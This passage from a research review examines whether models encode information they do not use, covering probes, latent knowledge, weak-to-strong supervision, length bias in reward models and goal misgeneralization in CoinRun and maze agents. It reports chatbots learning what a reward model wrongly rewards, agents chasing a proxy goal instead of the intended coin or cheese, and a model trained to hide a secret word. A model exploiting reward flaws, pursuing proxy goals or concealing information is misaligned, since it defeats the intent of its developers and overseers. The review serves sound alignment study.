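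In the terms used earlier, the last layer's weights were reasonably good but its bias was badly wrong. Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the constant, moving the average margin to about zero and raising accuracy to 82 percent. The table shows how the fault changes with model size.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
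| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over the margin shrinks from 0.076 to 0.008, so the larger models' output scores already contain almost everything the probe finds. The largest model's written answers are worse for an unrelated reason, because 113 of them contain neither YES nor NO.

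Villuri and colleagues also found cases that a new threshold can't fix. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin sometimes ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. When they asked the smallest model where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the answer seems to be missing from the model rather than unused.

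Some of the probe's success on logic came from detecting whether a conclusion sounded plausible, since a probe without access to the premises still reached 0.817. The probe may also have learned the task itself. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten surface features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. With 4-billion-parameter models and strict grading, the surface features reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states.

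### Facts that a model ranks correctly but doesn't state

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one, and defines a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. With two correct and three incorrect answers there are six pairs, so ranking five of them correctly gives 0.83. A wrong threshold can't explain the results, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change this share.

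One study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. A linear classifier on the hidden states ranked the answers on average 40 percent better than any score based on the models' output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the classifier's top-ranked answer improved accuracy by 12 percent relative to the model's default answer.

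The classifier learned from about 2,000 questions with graded answers, while the output probabilities had no such training, so some of the gap may come from that training. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) addresses a related problem by separating information that any model could extract from a question, such as its topic, from information specific to the model being tested. A probe on a second model's hidden states can pick up only the shared information.

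Other results are mixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that once question difficulty is known, hidden states early in a model's reasoning add little to predictions of which questions it will get right, but they still help distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites evidence that the gap between internal states and outputs is near zero on MMLU and ARC, two widely used knowledge tests.

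Researchers can sometimes recover information from a model's text alone, even when the model was trained to withhold it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word both from the model's internal states and with methods that used only its text.

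### Refitting after training on a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran the language-model experiment closest to last-layer retraining. They fine-tuned strong pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by weaker models, to simulate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The mistakes in the weak labels act similarly to a spurious feature, because a strong model that fits the labels closely will reproduce those mistakes.

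On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to the original model's final activations, and it was 72 percent accurate on average. After they fine-tuned the model on flawed labels from a weak supervisor, a new classifier fitted the same way reached 78 percent. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to decode, a result Burns and colleagues compare with the findings of Kirichenko and colleagues. This is better evidence of learning than a single refit, because the 72 percent baseline shows how much could already be decoded after pretraining. But the refit uses correct labels, which a weak supervisor lacks.

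A linear layer can sometimes be more accurate than the labels it learns from. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, which classifies 56.6 percent of ImageNet images correctly, to label 40,000 images. They then fitted linear classifiers to these labels on top of two frozen image networks pretrained without labels.

| Frozen network | Fitted to AlexNet's labels | Fitted to correct labels |
|---|---|---|
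| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Vision transformer | 64.2% | 74.9% |

Refitting a Waterbirds network on biased data brought no such benefit, probably because the background is easier to decode than AlexNet's mistakes. In other experiments, Burns and colleagues found that strong models generalize better when the errors in the weak labels are hard to imitate.

Among regularization methods, stronger weight decay and dropout brought no significant improvement, but stopping training at the best moment, as judged by correct labels, recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap between weak and strong performance on language tasks. Training on weak labels worked least well for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where it usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

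### Length and style in reward models

A reward model predicts which answers people prefer. Developers use it to train chatbots, so a chatbot can learn to do whatever the reward model wrongly rewards. A common design puts a linear layer with one output on top of a language model, so the reward model has a feature extractor and a linear last layer, like an image classifier. The core feature is the quality of the answer, and the proxies include its length and formatting. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models score close to chance once style no longer helps. These scores don't show whether the models fail to encode quality or encode it but give it too little weight.

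To test directly whether a reward model biased toward long answers has learned features of quality that it doesn't use, one could refit only its output layer on pairs in which the longer answer is better half the time. Most of the corrections that *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reviews work differently. Some balance the lengths in the training data or penalize long answers. One trains the model to output quality and length separately, then discards the length. Averaging several reward models reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the models often share the same errors.

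The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each character. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.001 per character as a baseline, so an answer that is 500 characters longer loses an extra 0.5 points, even when the question calls for the added detail. The paper's own method edits selected neurons in the trained model, with no retraining.

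A correction can also fail on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a probe to remove the effect of length, then tested the correction on a different set of answers. It made the bias worse for one model, raising the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.369 to 0.441. It made no significant difference for the models already trained to avoid length bias.

### The coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game with program-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin (the core feature) was always at the right-hand end of the level (the proxy). When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent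 usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. In Waterbirds, 5 percent of the training examples are exceptions, but models trained the ordinary way still do badly on them. One likely reason for the difference is that CoinRun's levels are too varied for an agent to memorize the exceptions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the training levels was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese could appear across a large region.

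These results show how to train a better agent, but they don't show whether the original one represents the coin. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward. Its predictions rose near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This shows that the critic's output doesn't depend on the coin, though its features might still encode the coin. The part that chooses actions may respond slightly to the coin, since the agents missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would.

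Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues came closer to a test in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained a second policy to decide when a CoinRun agent with this fault should hand control to an expert agent. One version of the policy received the game's images, and another received only the output of the faulty agent's second-to-last layer. They trained both on levels with randomly placed coins. The table gives the share of time steps on which each version handed control to the expert.

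| Input to the second policy | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game images | 11.4% | 0% |
| Faulty agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The version with the agent's features tended to call the expert near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the core feature is missing, and a new output layer would not help.

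The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Many coins were on ledges and visible to the expert, so calling the expert near ledges worked very well. The second policy therefore had little reason to use information about the coin. A linear probe trained to detect the coin would be a better test. No published study seems to have refitted only the output layer of a CoinRun agent on levels with randomly placed coins, which would be the agent equivalent of deep feature reweighting.

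### The cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was closer.

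Mini and colleagues found 11 of 128 channels about halfway through the network whose activity marked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most probable action at the point where the routes divide changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

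This network represents the cheese and uses it, but the corner sometimes influences its moves more, much as the background outweighs the bird. The information about the cheese also seems to reach the end of the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes a channel in the last convolutional layer that is more active when the path to the cheese leads up. The training levels may explain the difference from CoinRun. The cheese's position varied within its corner, so knowing exactly where it was helped the agent, whereas the coin was always at the end of the level.

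A linear layer may be unable to extract a goal even when the model represents it well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that a language model moving through a grid nonlinearly encodes a rough map with its own position and the goal.

### What makes these systems harder to correct

Deep feature reweighting needs a list of groups, which open-ended questions and game levels don't have. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains the agent to reduce its largest regret across individual levels, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward on a level. This resembles group DRO without group labels, but it still needs training levels in which the goal and the proxy lead the agent to different places. The paper also checks that agents with low reward are capably pursuing the proxy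 rather than playing badly, which is a different problem.

A classifier makes one decision per image, while a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If an answer has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.25, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a thousand, even if a probe ranks it highly. The output layer is also used for every task, so new weights that correct one kind of question can disrupt others. Even the single constant that Villuri and colleagues fitted worked only partly on other wordings of the same question, with accuracies between 63 and 83 percent.

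An agent's actions also determine what data it collects, whereas a classifier's predictions don't affect which image it sees next. When the CoinRun agent in Trinh and colleagues' study was allowed to call for help whenever it was uncertain, it mostly did so at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. A retraining set made from its own play would therefore contain few examples of turning back for a coin, and one made from an expert's play would leave out many situations that the agent gets itself into.

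Finally, retraining requires someone to decide what the goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The original reward didn't specify whether colour or shape mattered, so whoever builds a retraining set that rewards reaching the line is making that decision. The decision is harder for a goal such as giving good advice, because people disagree about the right answer and can't list every proxy in advance.

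*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts from an agent's training which goal it will pursue in new environments. Its data cover more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 environments. The data record only behaviour, so they don't show whether an agent that runs past the coin represents it.
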